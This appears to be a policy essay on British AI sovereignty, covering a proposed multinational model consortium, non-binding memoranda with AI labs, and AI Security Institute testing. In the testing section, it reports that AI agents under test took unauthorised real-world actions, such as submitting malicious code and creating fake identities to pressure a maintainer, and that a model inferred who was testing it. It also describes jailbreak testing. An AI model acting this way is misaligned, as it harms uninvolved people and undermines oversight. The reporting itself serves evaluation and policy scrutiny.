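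The proposers cite CERN and Airbus as evidence that states can build hard things together, but the two work very differently. CERN runs shared machines and publishes the results, while Airbus sells aircraft in competition with Boeing. A laboratory like CERN could produce research and perhaps an open model, but someone else would have to run the model for hospitals and ministries. If Britain wants a service that still works when an American one stops, it needs something closer to Airbus, with customers, support staff and computers running day and night, which costs much more than training a model.

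### Can the members afford it?

Training one leading model costs billions of dollars, and staying in business costs a lab far more. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised $242.6 billion (about £178 billion) in venture funding, according to the Lords Library. This total covers several years and excludes their revenue, so it does not measure annual spending, but it gives a rough idea of the scale at which British public money would have to compete.

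| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Venture funding of OpenAI and Anthropic together | about £178 billion | total to April 2026 |
| British public sector spending on digital technology | over £26 billion | each year |
| Sum that British companies want for sovereign AI | at least £20 billion | over five years |
| Sovereign AI fund, with its October addition | £560 million | total |

Investors have given the two labs more than 300 times what the government has put into Sovereign AI. Even the £20 billion in the companies' letter is only about a ninth of the labs' funding, and it is for data centres and power as well as models.

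A rough calculation shows why the Oxford researchers want partners. Suppose a competitive training run costs £1 billion this year, which is low by the Tony Blair Institute's account, and the cost rises about 2.6-fold each year, as Clifford's assumptions imply. Five yearly runs would cost roughly £1 billion, £2.6 billion, £7 billion, £18 billion and £48 billion, or about £77 billion. Britain's £20 billion would pay for the first three and run out during the fourth. Five countries with £20 billion each could pay for all five runs and have about £23 billion left for staff, failed experiments and running the models for users.

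On these assumptions, a consortium is affordable for a few years, but only if every member spends far more than Britain has so far. Britain would have to spend about 36 times what the Sovereign AI fund has received. The result also depends heavily on how fast costs grow. If they only doubled each year, five runs would cost £31 billion, and three countries could pay for them.

The proposers' main reply on cost is that the members need not spend as much as the Americans. The Paris Peace Forum points to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, and Mistral, a French one, which came close to the frontier for much less money. This is a good reply if the aim is a capable fallback, but a weaker one if the aim is to lead, because a lab in the lead can no longer save money by copying methods that others paid to discover.

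### A late model, many governments and a closing window

Even a well-funded consortium might deliver a model months behind the best American ones. That would be a failure in Leicht's worst case, where the best model brings a lasting advantage, but the model could still be worth having as insurance. If Washington cut off access again, an older model under shared control would keep most public services running, with cyber defence the main exception, and Britain would have less to fear from the next threat of a cutoff. The Oxford group hopes that rule of law and strong data protection will win customers who value reliability above capability. Nobody has yet shown that enough of them would pay more for a weaker model, so the members' governments would probably need to promise to buy from the consortium.

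Many American and Chinese experts would have to be replaced, along with much American hardware. Awad told MPs that foreign cloud companies control most of the machines on British soil, which could become unusable if the companies or their governments restricted access. A consortium that trained its model on rented American capacity would have the same problem. Buying the machines would help, but the members would still rely on foreign companies for the next generation of chips.

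Governance by several states could be harder still. Members would have to agree on where to put the computers, who could use the model in a war, and whether to release it openly. Such agreements are fragile. The British government pulled out of Airbus in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown, and a British company became a full partner only ten years later. One answer is to keep ministers away from daily decisions. *Building CERN for AI*, a European proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, would give researchers autonomy modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency. That may work better for research than for a service that hospitals depend on, where governments will want a say in who gets access first.

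Other researchers reject the goal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concluded in September that middle powers cannot match the United States or China at every level of AI and should not cut valuable ties. The Council for Science and Technology asked ministers to explore a publicly governed British model, which could be much smaller than anything the Oxford group has in mind and would serve mainly as a fallback.

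The consortium's supporters answer that waiting is also risky. Ben Harack, who contributed to the proposal, warned in an article for Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations that mid-sized economies could be "essentially sidelined" by the two great powers. The blueprint's backers wrote in November 2025 that coordinated bridge powers could still afford the cost of training, "but the window is closing". On Clifford's assumptions, the price of a competitive model has risen about 2.6-fold since then.

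## What the memoranda commit each side to

Britain has no frontier model of its own, nor a share in one, so its dealings with the labs rest largely on a few short documents on the government's website. By March 2026 ministers had signed memoranda on AI with Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chip designer NVIDIA. When an MP asked how many of these companies were headquartered in Britain, Kanishka Narayan replied that all of them had "significant office presence or headquarters in the UK", according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Four of the five are headquartered in North America, and the fifth, DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

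Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) followed on 16 June, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) on 21 July. Liz Kendall and Demis Hassabis signed the most detailed of the four, *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which came out on 11 December.

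| | Anthropic | Cohere | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | "Explore" AI tools for online government services | "Explore" tools for civil servants; pilots "may" follow | "Identify opportunities" across government and business | "Explore" a Gemini offer for departments; "seek to develop" a Gemini for schools |
| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the AI supply chain | Nothing | Identify "potential routes"; may explore joining AI Growth Zones | Support the launch of automated laboratories |
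| Security research | "Continue" work with AISI | May explore work with AISI | May expand existing work with AISI | Joint research and more information exchange with AISI |
| Access to models | None promised | Latest models for research fellows | None promised | "Priority technical access" for AISI; priority access to science tools for researchers |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
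| Legal force | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding | Voluntary, not legally binding; no financial commitments |

The first three agreements do not commit any company to pay Britain, meet a deadline, or show AISI a model before release, though Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with the institute voluntarily when they signed.

### How the verbs work

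The infrastructure section of the OpenAI agreement shows how little the wording requires. OpenAI "will work with DSIT to identify potential routes" to the government's infrastructure goals, which it could do in a single meeting. This work "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones", places where the government helps data centres with planning, grid connections and energy costs. Exploring participation would only require OpenAI to consider building or renting something there, and because of "may include", it could have ignored the Growth Zones altogether without departing from the text. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged this on the day of the announcement, when it described the contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

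Anthropic and DSIT wrote that they "intend to deepen" their partnership "by exploring additional opportunities" in science, supply chains and support for start-ups. They also hoped to use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its models, to inform policy. These are statements of intent, so either side could change its plans without breaking a promise. The firmest wording is that Anthropic "will continue" its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. But Anthropic could continue that research on older models while holding back its newest one, a possibility that became a practical problem in September 2026.

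Most of the Cohere agreement is just as conditional. The exception is a sentence about two fellowship schemes, one for researchers who want to apply AI in their own fields and one for AI researchers from overseas. Cohere "will provide fellows with access to their latest state-of-the-art models", along with expert support. An outsider could check this by asking the fellows, but the promise benefits only a small group.

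The government promised very little in return. It did not commit to buying anything from any of the four companies, and each memorandum left future procurement open, since public bodies normally have to let suppliers compete. This partly explains the memoranda's weak verbs, because a company has little reason to accept a firm obligation in exchange for meetings and goodwill.

### What DeepMind agreed to, and who signed for it

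Google DeepMind committed to more than the other labs. It agreed to exchange more technical information with AISI, including indicators of accelerating AI progress, and to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". British scientists "will receive priority access" to its latest research tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather model WeatherNext. The agreement runs for 36 months from the last signature, so it should end around December 2028.

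The parties did not specify in the access clause whom AISI has priority over, or whether it would get a model before release. "Technical access" could mean an ordinary account with higher limits, or a version of the model without the usual safeguards. Testers need the latter to find out what the model can do when someone gets around its safeguards. If Google gave AISI a new model an hour before everyone else, it could reasonably say that it had kept to the text.

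The other party to the agreement is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, which the document calls "Google DeepMind". The government therefore arranged access to a London laboratory's models with the laboratory's American owner, which has to obey American export controls. A binding contract could not override those controls, but it could require the company to give notice, or to keep an older model running for as long as the law allowed.

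The general terms also provide that taking part "will neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google when it competes for public contracts. This protects rival suppliers, and any other rule would be hard to defend. It also means that ministers cannot openly use public contracts, one of the few things a lab might fear losing, to reward a lab for giving AISI good access or penalise one for refusing.

Both signatories have since left the posts they held when they signed. Kendall signed for the Crown, so her side of the agreement has presumably passed to the ministries that took over DSIT's work.

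### What a non-binding agreement can do

A memorandum can still connect a company with the right officials. Together, the four documents name AISI, the Government Digital Service (GDS) and the Incubator for AI, a government unit that builds AI tools, as the teams that should work with the companies. Burnham's reorganisation left Anthropic's partners at GDS and AISI in different ministries.

Talks can also help a government decide what it needs before it buys. Cohere later signed a similar agreement with Québec, whose government was facing criticism over the cost of healthcare software. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* suggested that the province might want to define a possible contract more clearly before inviting bids.

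Publishing the text makes inaction more embarrassing, because outsiders can compare it with the results. Chi Onwurah called the OpenAI agreement "very thin on detail" within days, according to Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. In March 2026 ministers faced another question in Parliament, about whether they had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan named none. He pointed to the published texts and gave examples of work under way. The most impressive was that AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic each fix dozens of faults before releasing models, but that work came from testing partnerships the companies already had.

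If a lab stops cooperating, the government cannot sue for damages or insist on a notice period. It can complain in public, and the lab will weigh that against whatever it gains by stopping.

### Anthropic and the GOV.UK assistant

In January 2026 Anthropic and the government announced a project that grew out of their memorandum. Anthropic is helping GDS build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with people looking for work. The assistant is meant to answer questions, guide users through processes step by step, and remember earlier conversations if users allow it. According to DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, a pilot was due to begin later that year. By early December there was no public sign that it had started.

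Anthropic's engineers are working with civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the assistant alone. The government would then no longer depend on Anthropic's staff, but someone would still have to supply the assistant's model.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) has already changed the models behind its own chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which is a separate service. The chatbot searches official guidance for passages close in meaning to the user's question, then passes them to an Anthropic model, which writes an answer based only on those passages. Filters block unsuitable questions beforehand and check the answer afterwards. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how the team moved to Anthropic's models during development. In July 2025 OpenAI wrote that a government chatbot for small businesses ran on its technology, apparently an earlier version of GOV.UK Chat. GDS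 therefore seems to have replaced one American supplier with another, although it also rebuilt much of the surrounding software.

GOV.UK Chat is hard to credit to the memorandum, because GDS had a prototype in July 2023, about a year and a half before Kyle and Amodei signed. Early use was also modest. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026) reports more than 7,800 users and 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after a quiet release in March, or about two questions each.

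The clause on economic data may also have led to further work with AI companies. In June 2026 the government signed a joint statement on close collaboration with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DSIT's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. The government was also setting up an AI Economics Institute to track how AI is changing jobs, using data from businesses. Three of the four companies had never signed a clause like Anthropic's, so the clause was probably not the main reason they took part.

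### OpenAI and Stargate UK

OpenAI's agreement had produced less by early 2026. Valliance, an AI consultancy, made a freedom of information request to DSIT about progress, and the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the memorandum, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Valliance has a commercial interest in complaining about slow delivery, but the department itself made the statement. The reply covers only DSIT, however, and Narayan told Parliament in the same month that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice.

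In February 2026 OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. That was about a fifth of the £27 million then available, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The sum is small for OpenAI, but the pledge fits the memorandum's clause on safety research better than anything else the company has done in Britain.

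The infrastructure clause led to a much bigger announcement on 16 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, when OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, launched Stargate UK. They wanted to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain for users who need their data to stay under British law, such as public services and banks. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) linked the project to the memorandum and used the same kind of verb. It stated that OpenAI "will explore offtake" of up to 8,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. This meant only that OpenAI would consider leasing the chips through Nscale.

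OpenAI did not rent them. On 9 April 2026 it said it was pausing Stargate UK until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Nobody had applied for planning permission or started building for the project at Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) recounts a later Guardian report that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the launch.

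The complaint about energy is credible. Industrial electricity in Britain costs roughly four times as much as in America, according to The Next Web. Grid officials reportedly did not expect to supply power to another Nscale site, in Loughton, Essex, until the 2030s.

OpenAI's complaint about regulation is weaker. It was mainly about copyright, because in March the government had dropped a plan to let AI developers train on protected works unless the owners opted out. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called this reason "laughable" in Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, since other European countries have similar copyright disputes. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing. A month before the pause, it had reportedly abandoned the expansion of a data centre in Texas, where British copyright law does not apply.

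Bill McCluggage, the former government IT official, thought OpenAI might also have paused Stargate UK to press ministers for clearer support and policy. If so, it was using the promised investment as leverage over Britain. There is no evidence that this worked, and the government did not restore its copyright plan in response. But the pause does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* quotes a spokesperson saying the company was still "delivering on the commitments under our MOU", and OpenAI went ahead with plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States.

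Ministers had helped make the project look firmer than it was. DSIT admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing" the investment pledges companies made. The government had said that the North East Growth Zone, which includes Cobalt Park, was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (europeanpowell, 2026) reports that DSIT later explained this figure as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The blogger was summarising a report by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which he had advised.

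As of October 2026, Stargate UK was still on hold and OpenAI said it was still exploring the project, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). Microsoft had by then reportedly ended its contract at Loughton, a separate project. Google had agreed to take capacity at an Nscale site in west London, so not all American companies have given up on British data centres.

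Even if OpenAI had taken every chip, Britain would have gained less independence than the word "sovereign" in the announcement implied. Computers in Tyneside would keep sensitive data in the country, but OpenAI would still own the models running on them, and those models would still be subject to American export rules.

### Cohere and DeepMind

Cohere, which is based in Toronto, signed its memoranda with the British and Canadian governments when Keir Starmer visited Ottawa in June 2025. BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments* describes it as Canada's best-funded developer of large language models, with more than $900 million raised by then. OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised about 270 times as much by April 2026.

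Cohere sells its models to companies such as the Royal Bank of Canada as tools for particular kinds of office work. It does not compete at the frontier, and its models are less capable overall than the best from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 2026 it arranged to get at least 50 megawatts of computing power from a Saudi company, starting in late 2027, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere*. Microsoft's cancelled machine at Loughton would have used about the same amount.

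The British government has published little about the results of the Cohere agreement, including whether the fellows got their access. Ministers may have missed an opportunity by treating Cohere as another partner for exploring AI. Its main attraction is probably that it answers to the Canadian government and could supply a fallback that Washington does not control.

DeepMind has had less time to deliver. In February 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the work was "still in its early phases for many commitments", including the one on data sets, according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026). DeepMind's first automated research laboratory in Britain was due to open that year.

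There is better evidence on access to models. When Narayan announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. This fits the clause on priority access, but AISI may have got Gemini because Washington had not objected, rather than because of the clause. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, to withhold new models from British testers.

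### The model credits

The largest contribution from the labs came outside the memoranda, when OpenAI and Anthropic offered the AI Biosecurity Lab prepaid credits for using their models in October 2026. According to HM Treasury, the lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that uses AI in the life sciences, as partners.

The credits are probably worth much less than £200 million to Britain. That figure is a maximum, and the lab will benefit only from the credits it uses. Governments can also get discounts. Anthropic's *Partnerships* lists an agreement, also from October 2026, that gives American government bodies 40 per cent off its main products. If Britain could buy from both companies on those terms, the credits would save it at most £120 million.

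That would still be a useful gift for a new laboratory, because it would let scientists run far more experiments with frontier models than the public budget might allow. But the offer is weak evidence of British leverage, because Anthropic promised $150 million over three years to an American government science programme in the same month. The labs seem to make offers like this to governments they want to work with, including those with much more power over them.

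OpenAI and Anthropic also benefit. The Treasury called the credits a "vote of confidence" in Britain, and they are good publicity for the companies too. The lab's scientists will learn to work with Claude and GPT, and when the credits run out, the lab will have to pay for those models or spend time moving to something else. It cannot spend the credits on another supplier's models. If Washington restricts the newest models again, the lab may be left with credits for older ones.

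Ministers could reduce that risk by asking for terms the memoranda lack, such as a fixed period and a written promise of notice before any withdrawal. They could also make sure the lab's software works with an open model from the start. Some of the £100 million of public money, which is the part of the budget Britain controls, could pay for that.

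## What testing by the AI Security Institute gives Britain

Testing is probably the most useful work British officials do with the labs. It owes little to the memoranda, since AISI began testing unreleased models about a year before Anthropic signed the first memorandum. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for the work, to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers make their systems more secure. Ministers have added a third purpose, and Kendall's keystone argument is that labs and allies will value British testing so much that Britain can bargain with it. Each of these benefits needs its own evidence, because a lab could fix every fault AISI reports and still ignore Britain on everything else.

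### How a test before release works

The Indian Express reports that AISI gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the main developers. It cannot demand a model, order a change to one or stop a release. The developer therefore chooses which version to share, when to share it, and how many of its safeguards to switch off.

The safeguards on a finished product hide some of what the model can do. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, programs that check its inputs and outputs and block prohibited material.

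OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full list of what the lab provided. AISI received "helpful-only" versions of the models, without certain guardrails, as well as unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could read the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses as safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could examine others separately, and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

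OpenAI did not say how many days AISI's testers had. They began in May 2025, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and three months before it released GPT-5. They continued through both launches, and the two teams met about once a week. Other tests may leave less time. In early September 2026 a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If most of the testing took place that close to the launch, OpenAI had little time to make large changes.

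AISI measures models' capabilities with the safeguards off, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or help with dangerous biology. Its testers also try to get round the safeguards, looking especially for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safety rules whatever the user asks. By late 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in these and other ways.

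AISI also runs alignment tests, which check whether a model would misbehave if it had the chance. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem". A model shows it can do a task by completing it, but one that behaves well in a test may still misbehave elsewhere.

For a cyber test, staff build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and place an AI agent on an isolated computer connected to it. An agent is a model with tools that works through many steps without human help. The staff give it a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work until it succeeds or uses up its computing budget. They repeat the run ten times or more because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. AISI and the security company Irregular found that testers need to give recent models a large computing budget to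 see what they can do, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

AISI sends its findings to the developer. When it reported weaknesses to OpenAI, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked the new version. A developer can also accept the risk and release the model unchanged. AISI shares results with other parts of government and publishes some of them, often after the model has gone on sale. A full account of a working attack would help attackers, so the public sees only part of the evidence.

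### Money and staff

The government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. By February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 researchers in about four months. By May its technical team had grown to more than 30, and it had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the labs. It now has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff.

The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced for the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026 is for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury spread its new money for the AI Economics Institute over three years but did not say what period AISI's money covers, so AISI's annual budget is hard to work out. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models.

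### What AISI found in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI gave it two kinds of cyber test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones. Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of the institute's findings. The second was The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, and averaged 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

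OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the test on the same network soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, labs will keep producing models that can attack networks, even without intending to.

| Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
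|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Each model had ten attempts in the spring tests, so a gap between three successes and six could easily be chance, and results on The Last Ones alone cannot show which of these models was better. The networks were also easy targets, since UK AISI described them as small and undefended, and the agent started with a foothold inside.

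AISI then spent five months building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the network's security. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

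On 1 December AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The two Astra models solved the network in every run that reached the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. This is much firmer evidence than the spring results, because a model that succeeded three times in four would complete 12 runs out of 12 only about 3 per cent of the time.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, a dozen runs cost about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work. Once the newest model always defeats a network, testers cannot use that network to measure whether the next model is better, so the specialists have to start on a harder one.

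Some of the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. But a larger budget or a human guide might have improved their performance, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The test probably understates what the models could do with expert help and overstates how easily they could break into a company with a good security team.

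### The July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of AISI's own tests took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models 122 times in total, with cyber safeguards off and access to the real internet, which was then its normal practice. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports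 unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic also replayed one run from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people.

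Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, blamed the testers. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have run from the start. AISI accepted much of this criticism. It admitted it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved, and that errors in some of the instructions had led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. It reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of old tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

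The incident also changed the terms of access. Anthropic had already found that its models had reached real systems during tests run by another organisation. It paused all outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and by 31 August it had resumed them with conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) requires testers to seal off the test environment, check that the model can complete the task, write the limits into its instructions and monitor each run as it happens. These rules are sensible, and AISI was adopting similar ones. Still, a private company was setting conditions for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, presumably including the British state.

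### Knowledge for ministers

The clearest benefit is that British officials can check the labs' claims about what their models can do. Anthropic, for example, had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview sound powerful, and AISI could test whether it was. AISI's tests can also show where a company's own account is incomplete. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both accounts could be accurate, because the two organisations tested different situations, but a minister who had read only OpenAI's would have missed the problem.

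Other parts of government use the findings. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot properly maintain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh admitted the advice was not new, only more urgent. The Treasury's October package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in important infrastructure. That spending fits AISI's spring findings, though the Treasury did not credit any particular test.

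Testing also helps Britain judge whether an open model could serve as a fallback. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. AISI can test open models without a lab's permission. But the comparison covers only cyber skills, and AISI warned that it could not predict whether open models would soon match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

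AISI has been less successful at forecasting. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The spring models exceeded that trend too, and the prediction about Zero Energy failed at the first attempt. Ministers should probably treat AISI's reports as good evidence about current models but weak evidence about next year's.

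Some dangers may not show up in a short test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when Anthropic was monitoring its use inside the company. Models may also notice that they are being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to interpret. In April 2026, an agent that AISI had put in an isolated environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. This is weaker evidence of safety than a failed break-in, because a model might hide bad behaviour.

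If Britain lost early access, AISI could still test models once they were on sale, a few weeks later. But testing a model with its safeguards removed requires the lab's cooperation, and Mythos 5 never went on general sale. AISI may therefore be unable to independently test the models that worry security officials most.

### Fixes in the models

The best-documented fixes came from AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025. AISI sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or training its classifiers further. It also fixed a group of faults that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering its moderation system. By the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the whole system, and developing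 those techniques triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

Both organisations benefit from this account, which gives OpenAI a reputation for openness and AISI evidence of its usefulness. NIST, the American standards agency, also credits the two governments' joint work with concrete improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but its own testing centre took part in that work. Even so, OpenAI's account is more convincing than the usual thanks to a partner, because it describes particular kinds of fault and what the company did about each.

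It is harder to tell how much safer AISI has made the models. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended ones. The labs had also been working on their safeguards, which may explain some of the improvement. Apart from AISI's tests, OpenAI's testing of its biological safeguards included more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns. Some of the faults that AISI found would presumably have turned up anyway, perhaps after release.

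The fixes are also limited in scope. A company will readily repair a filter, because the repair costs little and protects its reputation. Holding back a finished model is far more expensive, and there seems to be no public case of a lab delaying or cancelling a launch because of something AISI found. The institute's results have not visibly changed a company's risk rating either. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk in September, before the Zero Energy results supported that rating in December.

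Secrecy could partly explain this. A lab might postpone a release by a week while it fixed a fault, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. Ministers who believe this happens could publish figures without naming products, such as how many serious faults AISI reported before each launch and how many the developer had fixed by launch day.

### Bargaining power

AISI's testing would give Britain bargaining power only if labs feared losing the institute's help, and the record suggests that they can manage without it. In April 2024, nearly six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the companies had still not let AISI test new models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Access improved later that year, when AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment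 Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second test. But TIME reported in August 2025 that Google DeepMind had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro model only after releasing it that March. Google's promise of priority access came four months after that report.

In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anything Anthropic lost by doing without British testers was not enough to delay the launch.

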